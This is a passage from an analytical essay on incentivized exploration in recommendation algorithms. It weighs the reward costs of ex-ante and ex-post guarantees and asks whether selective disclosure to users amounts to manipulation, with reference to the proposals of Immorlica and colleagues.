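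The reward lost to these guarantees varies widely. In the example, the cases where action 1 yields more than 10 reduce the reward by about 0.25 per person, compared with an average of about 17.5 for the best action. If the other actions' rewards are uniform over the same range and the default looks only slightly better, the ex-ante guarantee sacrifices at most an eighth of the achievable reward. But with ten actions and rewards from 0 to 10, an unrestricted algorithm achieves, for some priors, at least 6.3 times as much as the best one under the ex-ante guarantee. For other priors, replacing the ex-ante guarantee with the ex-post one cuts the reward by a factor of at least 2.2. These losses are permanent because the algorithm can never test some of the actions.

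In the running example, both guarantees reduce to full disclosure. Once action 1 has yielded a reward of r, any lottery between the two actions averages less than r unless r is at most 0.4. The loss is again 0.072 per round, so selective disclosure's entire gain there comes from advice that violates both guarantees.

The guarantees do not by themselves give people a reason to follow the advice. Bahar and colleagues provide one by hiding each exploratory recommendation in a phase of many people, most of whom are recommended only the default or the best action found so far. In the three-action example, their formula requires a little over 600 people per phase. The average reward still approaches the best that the ex-ante guarantee allows. However, the ex-ante guarantee protects people only until the lottery is drawn. If action 1 gives a reward of 8, the algorithm expects its advice to leave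 the person whom the lottery sends to action 3 worse off by 3.

### Is it manipulation?

The charge of manipulation is about more than the burden on early people. By controlling what people know, the algorithm gets them to do things they would refuse to do if they had all its information.

One reply to the complaint of manipulation is that the advice is incentive-compatible, meaning that each person expects to do at least as well by following it as by ignoring it. Advice can meet this low standard without benefiting the person who follows it. The second person in the running example gains nothing on average, and neither did the customers of the algorithm that earned a commission on action 2. When an algorithm explores, the value of its information at least goes to later people. In both cases, though, the person complaining of manipulation would compare following the advice with being told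 the truth, rather than with ignoring the advice.

Another reply is that the policy can be public. The theory assumes that people know the policy, so publishing it does not weaken the advice, and people who accept a rule they know have not been deceived about it. But they may still not understand it. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, many of those who followed advice against their own interest knew the policy's aim but had misunderstood the policy itself, so they hardly gave informed consent.

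People who consent to the rule might still not consent to each recommendation. A patient can agree to a blinded clinical trial once, before it begins. *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) notes that patients cannot observe which treatment they receive, whereas users of a recommendation system can see what it recommends. A user therefore decides each time whether to follow the recommendation, without the information to tell whether they are the one exploring.

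The remaining reply is to show people data instead of telling them what to do. Immorlica and colleagues propose policies that fix in advance whose results each person sees. They argue that these policies are as transparent as possible in the sense that each person sees everything that could have affected the results they are shown. The algorithm can also publish the plan before the first person arrives, so that people or an auditor can check whether it was followed. This makes cheating easier to detect than with bare recommendations.

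But the algorithm still withholds data, and the people who bear the burden see the largest differences in what they are shown. In the focus groups of two described earlier, one person sees that action 1 has always succeeded and another sees that it has always failed, while the platform holds hundreds of other results. In an appendix added in March 2026, Immorlica and colleagues answer that people are unlikely to notice small differences between long records. They add that batching and communication delays can cause such differences even when a platform tries to show everyone everything. This reply addresses the risk of complaints but not the charge of manipulation, because it relies on people not noticing.

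A better argument in the same appendix is that the fair comparison is between selective disclosure and bare recommendations. Full disclosure is more open, but it can leave everyone stuck with a worse action. Immorlica and colleagues also expect people to accept a large, unbiased part of the record if the platform publicly announces the principle. That is plausible for later arrivals, who see most of the record, but less so for focus group members, who see almost none of it.

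Practical problems could also undermine the claim that the data are unbiased. The appendix suggests leaving out results that arrive late, which is harmless only if lateness is unrelated to the reward. If disappointed diners post their reviews sooner than satisfied ones, the lists will make restaurants look worse than they are, even though nobody selected the reviews by content. Immorlica and colleagues list reporting that depends on the reward as an open problem.

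Restarting the policy whenever a restaurant opens preserves people's reasons to trust the data. But it raises the question of fairness again, because each restart creates new focus groups, whose members choose with little information about restaurants the platform already has ample data on. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that restarts may be undesirable in practice and that adding options without restarting may require new ideas.
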